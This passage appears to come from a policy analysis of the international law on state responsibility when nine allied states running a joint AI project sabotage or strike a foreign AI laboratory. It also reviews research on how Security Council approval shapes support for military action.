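The nine might create an organisation with its own legal personality, as Intelsat's members eventually did. The organisation would then answer for its own acts, and the Commission's 2011 articles cover when its members are also responsible. Membership alone does not make a state responsible, and under Article 58 a member does not become responsible by acting in accordance with the organisation's rules, for example by casting a vote. According to the commentary, hard cases may depend on the size of the membership and how closely the member was involved.

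As an exception, a member is responsible for the organisation's act if it has accepted that responsibility towards the injured state or led that state to rely on it. Under Article 61, a member also can't escape an obligation by getting the organisation to do what the member itself may not do. That article would probably apply to nine governments that set up an agency and then used it to sabotage a foreign laboratory.

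These rules have been tested less than the ones from 2001. When the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985 with huge debts, its creditors sued the member governments, and Britain's House of Lords rejected the claims in 1989. That case concerned commercial debts under English law, so it is a limited guide to responsibility for bombing. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members over the Kosovo war, but the International Court of Justice dismissed all ten cases on jurisdiction and never decided whether the members were responsible for NATO's actions.

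If the nine do not create a separate organisation, their joint agency may count in law as an organ of all nine. An injured state could then choose which of them to pursue. Nauru, for example, sued only Australia after decades of phosphate mining under an administration that Australia ran for itself, Britain and New Zealand. In 1992 the court let the case go ahead without the other two. Australia settled for 107 million Australian dollars the next year, and Britain and New Zealand contributed 12 million each.

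### A member that voted no and hosts the computers

Suppose one of the nine countries hosts the joint project's main data centre and votes against sabotage, but is outvoted. Its legal position depends much less on its vote than on what it knew and did afterwards.

| What the host did | Its likely position if the sabotage was unlawful |
|---|---|
| Kept the data centre running for ordinary research, and did not know that the attackers used some of the results | Probably not responsible for helping, because it lacked knowledge |
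| Learned that its data centre was running the operation, and let it continue | Probably responsible, despite its vote |
| Learned of the operation and cut off the computers being used for it | In a strong position, though it may have broken its treaty with the other eight |
| Provided nothing itself, but belonged to a joint agency with no separate legal personality | Exposed, because the agency may have acted for all nine |

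A no vote could even hurt the host in the second case, since it would prove that the host knew about the plan. To protect itself, the host needs a right to withdraw its territory and equipment from any attack it opposed. That right would again give it a practical veto unless the project had enough computers elsewhere. Forethought's plan to put only half the data centres in the United States would help provide them.

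The members should also agree in advance who pays for any damage. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects is a useful model. States that launch an object together are each liable for all the damage it causes, as is a state that only provides the launch site, but they may agree among themselves how to divide the cost. If an international organisation launched the object, the victim claims from the organisation first and can claim from its members if the organisation hasn't paid within six months.

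The nine could promise the injured state that it can collect full payment from any of them, and then charge the members that voted yes. This would be fairer to the host, but members that wanted the attack and expected it to pass without them would have a reason to vote no, making the vote a worse guide to what members believed. Charging every member something, and supporters more, would reduce that problem.

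### Whether approval lowers the cost

If the Security Council authorised an attack under Chapter VII, helping with it would normally be lawful. That is one reason to expect more help, and political scientists have suggested other reasons.

Alexander Thompson argues that when a powerful state seeks the UN Security Council's approval, it accepts delay and limits on what it may do, which shows other governments that its aims are limited. He also argues that foreign publics take the Council's approval as a sign that the policy is reasonable. Erik Voeten doubts that people see the Council as an impartial judge. He argues that its approval matters because it shows that the great powers have agreed on how far the strongest of them may go. Without that agreement, other states have more reason to resist.

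The two wars against Iraq fit either account. In 1991, when the Council had authorised the war, Turkey let American aircraft bomb Iraq from its territory, and other governments paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In 2003, when the Council had not authorised the war, Turkey kept American troops out, and the United States paid most of the cost itself. But the first war was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and no such invasion led to the second, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in support was due to the Council's authorisation.

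Evidence from public opinion separates the effects a little better. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter studied American presidents' approval ratings when the country used or threatened force between 1945 and 2001. Ratings rose more when the UN Security Council supported the action, by as much as nine percentage points. But the Council may have supported the actions that Americans would have liked anyway.

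Survey experiments avoid this problem by describing the same crisis to everyone and randomly varying who has approved the response. Stefano Recchia and Jonathan Chu used them in *Validating Threat* (2021) to study support for joining a coalition against another country's weapons programme. They argue that approval by an international organisation raises support largely because it convinces people that the threat is real. Such approval would be valuable for an attack on an AI project, since most voters cannot judge whether a recursion is close.

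It also means the nine would gain less by approving the attack themselves. Chapman argues that an organisation's approval is more informative when its members were reluctant to give it. The nine would profit from losing a competitor, so approval from India or Brazil would probably persuade more people than a unanimous vote of the alliance.

Polls taken before an attack may also be a poor guide to what people will accept afterwards. In March 2003 the polling company MORI found that about three quarters of Britons would support a war on Iraq if inspectors found proof of banned weapons and the Council approved, but only about a quarter would if neither happened. Neither did, yet once British troops were fighting, more than half the public supported the war for a time.

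Nobody seems to have run such an experiment about an attack on a data centre, though it would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe an outside AI project to people in the nine countries, vary whether the alliance, the Security Council or nobody had approved a strike, and ask whether their government should lend an airfield. They could tell some respondents that their own government had voted against the strike. Answers from countries likely to host the bases and data centres would be most useful, because those governments would have to justify the risk to their own voters.
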